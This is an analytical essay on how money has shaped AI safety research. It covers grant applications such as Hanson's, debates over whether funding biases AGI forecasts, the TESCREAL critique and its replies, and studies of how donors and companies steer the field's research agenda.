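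Hanson wanted to study a future in which people reach human-level AI by gradually accumulating ordinary software, and no single company or government controls the result. In the first year, he would collect existing models of what software costs to write, test and adapt. In the second, he would treat near-human AI as another kind of software and use those models to predict how its development would affect society. He would spend the third year on talks, papers and perhaps a book. He planned to explore many consequences roughly instead of modelling a few precisely, a method he had used in a forthcoming book about a society of emulated human brains.

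He also had to argue that the money would make a difference. He wrote that nobody had deliberately funded the earlier book, and that he had been able to write it because he had a secure university post. Without a grant, he wrote, he would probably turn to one of his other interests and nobody else would take up the project.

The Future of Life Institute apparently did not fund him, and no record gives a reason. The budget covers three years from May 2016 and lists Open Philanthropy as the sponsor.

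| Item | Three-year cost |
|---|---|
| A quarter of Hanson's academic-year salary | $64,332 |
| Half of his summer salary | $41,639 |
| A research assistant | $92,968 |
| Staff benefits | $31,120 |
| Travel to conferences | $7,418 |
| A computer and software | $3,000 |
| University overheads, at 10% | $24,048 |
| **Total** | **$264,525** |

Nearly all the direct cost was for people's time. The Future of Life Institute allowed overheads of up to 15%, so the university could have charged another $12,000 for the same research.

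Open Philanthropy made the grant in June 2016 and added $12,910 a year later, when the university raised its charge for releasing Hanson from teaching. According to Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, the funder did not consider his scenario necessarily the most likely one. It wanted more scenarios examined carefully, and it was fairly confident that nobody else would pay. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI risk and knew that Hanson disagreed with a common version of that worry. Two months before making the grant, its staff had interviewed him about his doubts that AI would suddenly race ahead of people (*Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University*, 2016).

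Hanson seems to have changed nothing for his new sponsor, Open Philanthropy. The description attached to its budget still ends with a warning about what will happen if the Future of Life Institute refuses the money.

### From "singularity" to "robust and beneficial"

Hanson changed his vocabulary over the years. In 1998 he edited a discussion of Vinge's idea of the singularity, and in 2008 he published an article called "Economics of the Singularity". In the description of his 2015 project he wrote about "AI safety", "AI risk" and "human level AI", and the word "singularity" appears only in the attached list of publications. Near the beginning of the description he conceded that "we prefer robust solutions", probably with the wording of the competition in mind.

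The Future of Life Institute defined beneficial AI as AI that is good for society, and robust AI as AI whose benefits are guaranteed. It summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This resembles what the Singularity Institute had meant by Friendly AI, but without the self-improving machine or any forecast. A computer scientist who thought superintelligence was centuries away could apply in good faith for a grant to study software that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Beneficial AI also covered weapons and jobs, which had never been central concerns for the singularitarians.

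Bostrom's institute had avoided the older word from the start. In 2005 it said on its website that it would study humanity's "long-term prospects", and by 2008 it was promising to bring "excellent scholarship" to "big picture questions". Sandberg calls the later wording blander.

No known source says that anyone adopted the phrase "robust and beneficial" to raise money. The open letter was already using it when Musk announced his gift, and Musk was already worried about AI, so he had little need for milder language. Its main audience was more likely the computer scientists the organisers hoped to recruit. MIRI had given a similar reason for changing its name, and Sandberg recalls that his colleagues began publishing at AI conferences partly because researchers doubted that AI safety was a real science. But once the Future of Life Institute had money to distribute, applicants had a financial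 reason to use its language.

The European grant is better evidence that a researcher chose words to suit a funder. The official summary of Bostrom's project refers to "speculative but potentially catastrophic consequences" and never mentions existential risk. When the Future of Humanity Institute announced the same grant to its own readers, it wrote that the money would let the team "continue their work on existential risk". But the team's later report to the council uses the term several times.

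## The charge that the need for money distorts AI forecasts

An applicant who changes a few words to suit a funder does little harm, but a forecast bent for the same reason can mislead everyone who plans around it. Critics have long suspected that people who need money predict that powerful AI is close, or that disaster from it is. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the charge at length in a 2019 post called "The AI Timelines Scam". ("Timelines" are forecasts of when AGI will arrive.)

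### Taylor's argument

Taylor began with an unnamed AI organisation whose staff thought AGI would probably arrive within twenty years. They kept many of their reasons secret, because publishing them might help somebody build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. Taylor then gave three reasons to expect exaggeration across the field.

The first was funding. An AI project is worth more if AI is achievable soon, so a leader who predicts early success can justify a bigger budget. Her example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union later backed the project with what Taylor put at €1.3 billion. He did not succeed. (Taylor wrote that the project already looked like a failure by 2013. That is too early, since it only started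 that October, but hundreds of neuroscientists did protest against it in 2014.)

Taylor's second reason was fear of rivals. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build AI from many processors doing logic in parallel. It cost about $400 million and missed many of its goals, but it alarmed the Americans. Companies formed a research consortium, and the Defense Department started a large programme partly in response. When the Japanese project ended in 1992, some American computer scientists privately told The New York Times that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get more government money. This is the best evidence in Taylor's post because it comes from inside the field and describes an adaptation effect directly, though the scientists were anonymous and were describing colleagues, not themselves. The argument that careful researchers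 must build AGI before careless ones do sounded to Taylor like the same kind of story.

Finally, she argued that the field punishes doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI in 1965, he later said, his colleagues at MIT "dared not be seen having lunch with me". In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out on Twitter that a pioneer of deep learning now seemed to agree with his criticisms of it. Researchers answered that he had no solution of his own, or that he should write for AI conferences instead of The New Yorker. Taylor argued that if critics must bring their own plan for building AGI, the field will listen only to people who have one, and nobody will be left to argue that AGI is far away. She added that a well-regarded person in AI safety had discouraged her from publishing technical arguments about timelines, in case they sped up work on AGI.

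The Marcus example is the weakest part of the case, because his critics, though annoyed with him, were not predicting AGI soon. One of them, Zachary Lipton, told Taylor that she had quoted him slightly out of context and that he was considerably more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus was. She added notes to the post acknowledging this.

Taylor concluded that social pressures pushed estimates of when AGI would arrive towards early dates. She thought the effect was already large, because in one survey 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She did not accuse most forecasters of lying, or claim to be certain that AGI was more than twenty years away.

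### What her readers answered

Several LessWrong readers thought that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about a bias towards late dates. Many AI researchers remembered the funding collapse of the 1980s and feared another if the public expected too much, so they saw a distant forecast as the respectable one. By 2019 Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, had all said publicly that AGI was a long way off. A researcher could also get most of the financial benefit of an early forecast, and avoid awkward questions about human extinction, by saying that AGI was remote but that ordinary AI would transform industry.

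Another reader observed that most of the people he knew with early forecasts worked for nonprofits, which had no product to sell. That only partly answers the charge because, as someone else pointed out, universities and research institutes sell guidance, and a technology with great promise and great dangers is good for anyone in that business.

Some statements that sound like biased forecasts may only reflect sensible planning. Suppose a safety researcher thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in ten years or in forty. She may still spend most of her time on the ten-year case, because far fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and her effort will count for more. An outsider who hears her talk only about the next decade could easily conclude that she expects AGI within it.

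There was also a technical disagreement that looking at people's incentives could not settle. Some of Taylor's scepticism rested on a draft that gave a 99% probability that the number of simulated lifetimes needed to train a human-level AI would be at least 10,000 times the number of Go games DeepMind's program AlphaZero played in training. One critic put the probability at about 50%, and noted that the draft described the figure as mostly guesswork. A disagreement that large could easily lead two people with the same income to make forecasts decades apart.

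One reader of Taylor's post, who summarised it for other safety researchers, thought the funding incentive she described was real and fairly strong in practice, but did not think her evidence about the field's treatment of its critics showed it. Another suggested a reasonable compromise on secrecy, in which an organisation would publish its forecast as a set of probabilities and state how much of it depended on private reasons. Outsiders would then at least know how much they were taking on trust.

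### Promises for grants and fear for donations

Singularitarians had argued about these motives on the same site in about 2010. One argument was that people trying to build AGI wanted big results quickly because such results bring in grants and investors. Ben Goertzel's later proposal to Jeffrey Epstein fits this description, since he offered a machine with the intelligence of a small child five years after the money arrived. Because a promise like this depends on the funding, nobody can show that it was wrong if the money never comes. Hugo de Garis did receive funding, and he publicly missed his targets.

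The charge was also made against the Singularity Institute. A persistent critic argued that a group warning of doom is founded by the people most worried about a danger, attracts others who are just as worried, and then tries to grow, as any organisation does. Donors give more when they think the danger is greater, so the group's staff always have a reason to say that it is great. The critic concluded that such a group might be competent and even right, but would be a poor source on the actual probability of disaster. One of the institute's defenders agreed that such groups attract people who are already worried, and said that people should look at other sources as well.

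AGI builders complained that the warnings also cost them money. One protested that the institute's supporters made AGI code look like a nuclear warhead, and asked whether they were trying to stop his colleagues from getting any funding. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, lists a similar fear among researchers that talk of risk may endanger their grants and invite regulation. So warnings could raise money for a safety charity while threatening the income of nearly everyone else in AI, which gave the larger group a motive to play down the danger.

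The best reply to the critic was that anyone who wanted to get rich from fear would have chosen something else to warn about. The critic had put the institute's income at around $200,000 a year. A defender replied that charities for earthworms probably raised more, and somebody soon found that Buglife, a British charity for invertebrates, had reported $863,444. The critic's figure turned out to cover only salaries, but the institute's whole budget for 2008, about $500,000, was still less than Buglife's figure. The defender added that the institute's message wasn't even frightening and was almost designed to be disbelieved, since outsiders mocked it as the "rapture of the nerds".

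This argument is convincing about why the founders chose the subject. It doesn't show that they were unbiased once they depended on the subject, and the critic had said he worried more about ideas than money. The argument is also dated, because the subject stopped being a poor way to raise money once cryptocurrency investors began giving MIRI millions, though nobody could have planned on that in 2000.

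Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) give a weaker answer in a later survey, also with the short title *AI Risk Skepticism*. They write that safety research cannot be a significant "scheme" to collect money, because humanity would be better off if the researchers found the problem easy and lost their jobs than if nobody had ever looked. That may be a good reason to pay for the research, but it doesn't show what motivates the researchers, who could do useful work even if they did it for the money.

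The institute's history is better evidence. Its warnings attracted Jaan Tallinn, who was already worried, but they probably cost it money from Peter Thiel, its largest donor for years. Yudkowsky's despairing announcement in 2022 also seems a poor way to raise money from donors who had been paying him to make AI safe.

### What the collections of forecasts show

The Singularity Institute helped create the first large dataset on the question. Two of its researchers searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, reduced each of these dates to a single year and tested two popular theories about why forecasters go wrong.

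Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the theory that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, though it would suit a movement that hoped for much longer lives. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. They did find a pattern consistent with a second theory, that forecasters always put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away. That distance is supposed to be ideal for a career, because the work sounds relevant now and nobody can prove the forecast wrong before its author retires. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the retreat of the 1980s, showed much the same pattern.

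Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of an argument or a model. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, had therefore been counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four kinds of forecaster.

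| Forecaster | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose the ten-to-twenty-five-year range. Taylor's theory predicts this, because they were the ones asking for money to build AGI. But Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages could have come from groups as small as 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If AGI researchers made only 13 predictions, the share in that range would fall from 54% to 38% if two of those predictions had been outside it.

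*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, compares the same kinds of people in another way. The most optimistic AGI researchers and the most optimistic AI researchers differed by about five years, but the least optimistic in each group differed by at least sixty. The need for grants doesn't easily explain the forecasts of the futurists, who were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers although most of them had no laboratory to pay for. Some had books to sell, but most members of the Extropian email list did not, and their 2002 poll still pointed to a great change only fifteen years away. Vinge and Good had also made early forecasts without a project that needed funding.

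So enthusiasm often comes before the money. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives rough sizes for two biases that would follow from this. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and this selection effect might make a group's median forecast about two decades too early. Early dates are also more likely to be published, which might add a little less than one decade. Both figures are guesses by people who knew the data well. The larger bias comes mainly from people choosing their own careers. Funders may then select again among those who enter the field, but AI Impacts did not estimate that effect.

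The collections cannot show whether funders choose forecasters who already agree with them or forecasters change their predictions to suit funders, because the spreadsheet contains several predictions by a few people but nothing about their income. At least one grant counts against the charge, because Open Philanthropy was worried about AI but still paid Robin Hanson to study a slow and gradual scenario.

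Surveys avoid one of these problems, since they collect answers from people who would never have volunteered a date. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The researchers' combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), also checks whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to take part. A survey of AI researchers still misses people who stayed out of AI because they thought it was hopeless.

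The wording of a question affected forecasts more than any plausible financial bias would. The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which should be slightly easier than doing every task. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reports that researchers in 2023 gave a date of 2116 for occupations, sixty-nine years later than their date for tasks, so most of them can't have had a settled forecast that money could distort.

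### How the forecasts have fared

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. It has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, to illustrate why forecasting is hard. They argued that progress that needs only money and labour is fairly predictable, but that nobody can sensibly put a date on a new insight. A proof found with the help of AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. They were right that insights are hard to date, which meant that one could come earlier than expected as well as later.

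AGI in the full sense has not arrived. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, and Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its newest model did work at least as good as a professional's on 41.3% of them, up from 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier. Taylor attacked the forecast that AGI would arrive by 2039, and the technology executives predicted it by 2029. Both forecasts could still prove correct, and both look far more reasonable than they did when she wrote.

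The later forecasts have done worse. In 2016 the surveyed researchers gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2061. In 2022 the date was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. A forecasting tournament in 2022 included superforecasters, people with unusually good records on political and economic questions, most of whom had no stake in AI. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. They set a high bar for AGI, which meant cheap machines that could fully replace human labour or something equally drastic, and their forecast can't be proved wrong for decades. But it now looks much too low, so having no money at stake evidently did not protect them from error.

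Early forecasts have a poor record. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, the Fifth Generation project fell short of its goals, and the Extropians' forecast for 2017 did not come true. Someone who always predicted AGI in twenty years would have been wrong for most of the history of AI, but would look fairly good today.

The thirteen-year change in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 coincided with a surge of investment in AI, so researchers may have been adapting to the money. But ChatGPT and its successors had also just appeared, and researchers could see for themselves what the new systems did. Hinton had called AGI remote in 2018. When he shortened his forecast in 2023, he also left a well-paid job at Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, which suggests that he, at least, changed his mind because of the evidence.

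One reader returned to Taylor's post about six years later and wrote that the enthusiasts, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that most people underrated AI. That is fair, and it also counts against Taylor, who had said she would have written a substantially different post, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. But it doesn't rebut her main accusation, which was about how people arrived at their forecasts.

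Imagine a founder in 2019 whose evidence supports a 20% chance that AI will do a programmer's daily work by 2026. He tells investors 70%, because 20% would not get him a second meeting. The event happens, and his forecast looks better than that of an honest rival who said 20%, even though he inflated it and would have said 70% on weaker evidence too. Investors can't detect the exaggeration from one outcome. They could if he had made a hundred such forecasts about unrelated events, because about twenty would have come true instead of seventy. Forecasters of AGI never build up a record like that, because they are all predicting the same event and it can happen only once.

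## The charge that wealthy donors set the research agenda

Critics of AI safety say that a few rich donors led the field to study the wrong questions. No event will ever prove them right, although a bad forecast eventually fails. Some critics allege a selection effect, in which donors fund researchers who already share their views. Others allege an adaptation effect, in which researchers adjust to what donors want, including by keeping quiet about their doubts to protect their income. In the most sweeping version of the charge, donors and researchers belong to one ideological movement, so donors had no need to pressure researchers.

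### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made this last case in an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and Torres is the critic who had commented on the closing of Bostrom's institute. The year before, they had coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope, set out in a 2010 manifesto by Ben Goertzel, that people will merge with their technology and spread through the universe. Rationalism refers to the community around LessWrong, and longtermism is the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority.

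Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, reports that they drew on the writings of the movement's leading figures, journalists' findings about who paid whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven ideologies share ancestors, members, rich supporters, discriminatory attitudes and a vision of the future as either paradise or apocalypse. Their ancestors include the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, describes the values behind much of the work on AGI as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition" on its own page, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

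Gebru and Torres's more practical complaint about the research agenda is that nobody can design a proper test for a machine that is supposed to do everything, whereas an engineer can test a program built for one job. They want researchers to go back to systems with a defined purpose. DARPA's managers had come to prefer similar systems in the 1980s, for quite different reasons.

They also think the pursuit of AGI takes money from more useful work. Globaia's illustrated guide to the paper, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, retells one of their examples. The chief technology officer of Lesan, a start-up that does machine translation for Ethiopian languages, reported that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big companies' models did poorly in those languages. This is a selection effect, and a harmful one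 if the officer was right about the reason. But those investors didn't have to believe in the singularity to misjudge the market.

### The money in the paper

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute, later MIRI | More than $1.6 million | Gifts |
| Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Not stated | Early investment |
| Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others | OpenAI, at its founding in 2015 | $1 billion pledged | Pledges |
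| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, in 2017 | $30 million | Grant |
| Sam Bankman-Fried's companies | Anthropic | $500 million | Investment |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $5.16 million | Grant |

The links are real and the same few names recur, but the links differ in kind. Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, bought a stake in Anthropic that could make a profit. Thiel got no financial return from the Singularity Institute and could only hope that it would do what he wanted.

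Retellings also make some of the links look stronger than they are. Globaia dates Thiel's $1.6 million to the institute's founding in 2000, but he did not start giving until the winter of 2005–06. By then Yudkowsky had already written his principles, his design for Friendly AI and his case against regulation, so Thiel's money can't explain any of them. The guide also lists the grant to the Center for AI Safety under Musk's company xAI because the centre's director advises xAI, but the company did not receive the grant.

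### From shared funders to shared ideas

Jaiswal lists eight current or former billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with the bundle: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Bankman-Fried, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. By this account, they have together put tens of billions of dollars into it. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these beliefs and may never have heard of them. Their claim is about the people who set the goals and provide the money, so it mostly concerns how funders choose what to support, with ideology explaining their choices.

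The weak step in this charge is inferring shared beliefs from funding. Thiel and Tallinn funded the same institute in the same years, Thiel because he wanted radical technology sooner and Tallinn because he feared it. When one donor funds several recipients, that shows only that the donor liked something about each of them, and two donors to the same recipient may have liked different things about it.

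In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres compares the quarrel between people who fear AI and people who want it developed faster to a dispute among "family members who share most everything else". Torres argues that both sides want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies, and differ only over whether society is ready for superintelligence. On this view, Thiel and the institute also fell out despite sharing most of their goals.

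That may be so, but if both agreement and bitter disagreement count as signs of a single movement, the theory needs some other test that it could fail. A survey could ask the staff and funders of these organisations whether they accept each of the seven beliefs, to see whether people who hold one usually hold the rest. Little evidence of this kind is available, but it suggests at least one large difference, which is political. Most of the Extropians who answered the 2002 poll called themselves libertarian or anarchist. *Against TESCREALISM*, a hostile blog post, puts the share of effective altruists who place themselves on the left or centre left at 72%.

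The theory fits the period from 2000 to 2012 better than the present, because in those years a few dozen people did connect the movements behind the first five letters of the acronym. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist and was apparently great friends with them. But Goertzel, who wrote the cosmist manifesto, had been director of research at the Singularity Institute, whose founder was an Extropian and whose conference Thiel helped to start.

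Personal ties are also better evidence of influence than the payments are. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 and later led its largest funder. He is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, Religion News Service reports. Neither fact shows what research would have happened without these ties.

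### The replies

The most common objection is that a belief's origins do not make it false. *Against TESCREALISM* calls the argument from eugenics a genetic fallacy, and compares it to calling someone a eugenicist because their great-great-grandfather was one. The post applies the same reasoning to money. Torres had criticised Luke Muehlhauser for working at an organisation that took donations from Thiel, and the post replies that, by that logic, everyone at the Red Cross would be tainted if Thiel gave to it.

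The objection succeeds against anyone who concludes from Huxley's career that AI is not dangerous. It doesn't apply to the historical question that Gebru and Torres asked, because ancestry is relevant to where a goal came from. It also doesn't rule out one use of the funding evidence. If donors paid only researchers who already feared AI, the arguments for fearing AI would be as good or as bad as before, but the number of researchers who accept them would give others little reason to do so.

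Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, concedes more to Torres and Gebru. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan argues that the label usefully picks out assumptions that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, even though the two disagree about nearly everything. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take elections and free speech for granted. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats people who share these assumptions as though they held all the same beliefs. Plenty of effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but reject transhumanism.

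Brennan also argues that the dispute over priorities is about facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they think AI may drive humanity extinct in thirty years, not on what they think about future generations. This is a good reply to the charge that longtermism distorts research, but it defends the donors less well, since a funder who is wrong about the facts can steer a field as badly as one with a mistaken philosophy.

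The philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL label "highly polemical" and complained that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. The sociologist James Hughes wrote with Eli Sennesh that it works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out the progressive wing of each philosophy, though they shared some of the hostility to the billionaires. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) suggests separating the concept of AI safety, which nearly everyone can accept, from particular conceptions of it, much as people agree that justice matters but disagree about what it requires. The ideas that critics attack as TESCREAL belong to one conception of safety, in which AGI has a special place in human history. Other conceptions could replace it, and if a few donors fund only that one, the complaint about their influence still applies even if the label is abandoned.

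### What the studies of the field measured

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, also published in First Monday in 2024, examines how the field reproduces itself. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and studies how the community does this through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of computing, joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The student notices only later how much one community has shaped these decisions.

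The paper's main finding is that community-building and research reinforce each other, and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations carry the ideas with them. Money enters at several points, most directly through prize competitions, because whoever puts up the prize also picks the question. But describing these channels doesn't show how much money flowed through them, or what students would have worked on without a campus group.

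The study mentions one event that comes close to an experiment. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes, many of which strengthened the community. FTX then went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, yet the study found the community "still going strong". If the ideas had depended on that donor, they should have faded. But other donors were still paying, so this is weak evidence of what would happen if they all stopped.

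*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list. Of the papers kept, 2,874 were classed as safety, 2,959 as ethics (bias, fairness and other present harms) and 609 as a mix of the two.

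Roytburg and Miller then mapped who wrote with whom, using the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, a much higher share than when they shuffled the group labels at random. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics.

The separation is real, but the overall figure may overstate it. About half the authors in the network had a mixed record. Safety specialists wrote with other safety specialists 73.5% of the time, and ethics specialists wrote with other ethics specialists 68.2% of the time. The overall figure is higher than both, so it probably either includes collaborations between two authors with mixed records as within-group work or leaves those authors out.

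None of these measures records who funded the research. Different donors could have produced the gap, but so could different training. Safety research grew out of philosophy and technical machine learning, while ethics research drew on social science and critical theory. The nearly equal totals also count against the idea that safety money drove ethics research out of the conferences, at least over the period as a whole.

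Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290), overtaking ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro attribute the rise of AI safety to "political and monetary influence".

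Part of the contrast follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. The model had to put each paper in exactly one class, and the instructions assigned discrimination to ethics and catastrophic risk to safety. A paper mainly about racial bias in a chatbot would therefore count as ethics, however much its authors cared about safety. The language models that appeared in those years contributed to the rise by giving safety researchers something to experiment on, which the Singularity Institute never had. Money probably helped as well. Silva and Oduro coded the papers' topics, methods and evidence but not their funders, so their data cannot separate the two causes.

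Most scientific papers name their funders, so a researcher could test whether donors influence the agenda by matching funders to topics and following each author from before the first grant to after it. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost, since the two groups should have started out much alike. It could show whether funding affects who stays in the field (selection) or which topics they study (adaptation). No such study of AI safety appears to exist.

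### Fear of the funder

Some of the strongest complaints have come from inside the field. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that research on existential risk relied on a flawed approach and needed more varied definitions and tools. It also reported that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI (not all of it concerned with human extinction), $99 million for biosecurity, and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks.

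Carla Zoe Cremer wrote that it was the most emotionally draining paper they had ever produced. They lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in disagreements over whether to publish it, whether the authors they criticised would be upset, and whether funders would turn against them and the institutions where they worked. This is a fairly subtle allegation that researchers adapt to their funders. Those who expect a funder to punish criticism may keep quiet even if the funder would have done nothing.

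Other effective altruists later made the same complaint and cited several people who admitted keeping silent for fear of losing funding. When a reader asked which criticisms had been suppressed, they answered that examples would naturally be few because frightened critics do not publish. The answer is logical, but it means a shortage of examples is not evidence for or against their complaint. An anonymous survey could provide better evidence by asking researchers whether they had ever dropped a criticism and whose reaction they were worried about.

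Some funders have paid for dissent. Open Philanthropy supported Robin Hanson's work on a scenario it did not consider the most likely. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is the main funder of the news site Transformer, which disclosed the tie in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a long article about groupthink in the field. These cases show that criticism does not automatically rule out a grant, but they don't show how many critics never sought one.

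The concentration of money makes the fear understandable. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, and that most AI safety nonprofits rely on donors who share their worries because federal agencies have little interest in the subject. AlgorithmWatch, which is critical of talk about superintelligence, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million. The totals cover different periods and categories, so they cannot be added, but by either one, a researcher whom this one funder dislikes loses the field's biggest source of grants.

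The best example of money apparently changing what researchers study is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". He isn't a neutral witness, since he advises a competitor of Anthropic and his centre has itself taken money from Open Philanthropy. In a 2024 paper, the interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described how academics who study language processing came to embrace the label. "Students need advisors," they wrote. "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." They were partly joking, but they were describing an adaptation effect they had watched happen. The effect may have been shallow if the academics mainly renamed work they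 were already doing.

Another complaint is that grant-makers who used to be researchers give too much to research and too little to political advocacy. The alleged bias would not require bad faith, since a former researcher can judge a research plan more confidently than a lobbying campaign. Open Philanthropy spent $55 million to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as Cremer and Kemp note, but a policy institute that publishes studies is still a research body. Someone could test the complaint by giving the same applications to grant-makers with different backgrounds and comparing their choices, though even a clear difference would not show which group had chosen better.

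### Governments and companies as paymasters

The government had such power over AI research before donors did. DARPA's move from open-ended grants to contests changed the field far more visibly than any philanthropist has. It is also the best-documented case of a funder setting the agenda in AI, since nobody has yet studied AI safety's donors as closely as Koch and Peterson studied the DARPA change.

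The comparison with government funding doesn't excuse the donors. Officials spend public money and answer to elected politicians, at least in principle, and an agency that invites proposals has to publish what it is looking for, so critics can object. A private donor can decide what to fund in a private conversation, without giving critics that chance.

Money from the National Science Foundation would make AI safety less dependent on donors, but it might not pay for the same research. Expert review would bring in outsiders and could earn the field some of the trust that its own forums have not. But the reviewers would mostly be mainstream computer scientists, and until recently many of them considered the subject "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Applicants could respond by labeling ordinary reliability work "safety". Public funding might also be slow. Marius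 Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and a federal grant is unlikely to be quicker. Whether public money would help depends on how much of the field's current agenda deserves to survive outside review, and the two sides already disagree about that.

Technology companies have more control over the research agenda than either donors or agencies, because they own the most capable models and employ many of the people who study them. The clearest first-hand account of researchers adapting to that control comes from a former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named. The employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked research before publication, mostly for how it would look. Researchers who expected a paper to fail that check wondered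 why they should start the project. The employee said this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". A former OpenAI researcher added that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

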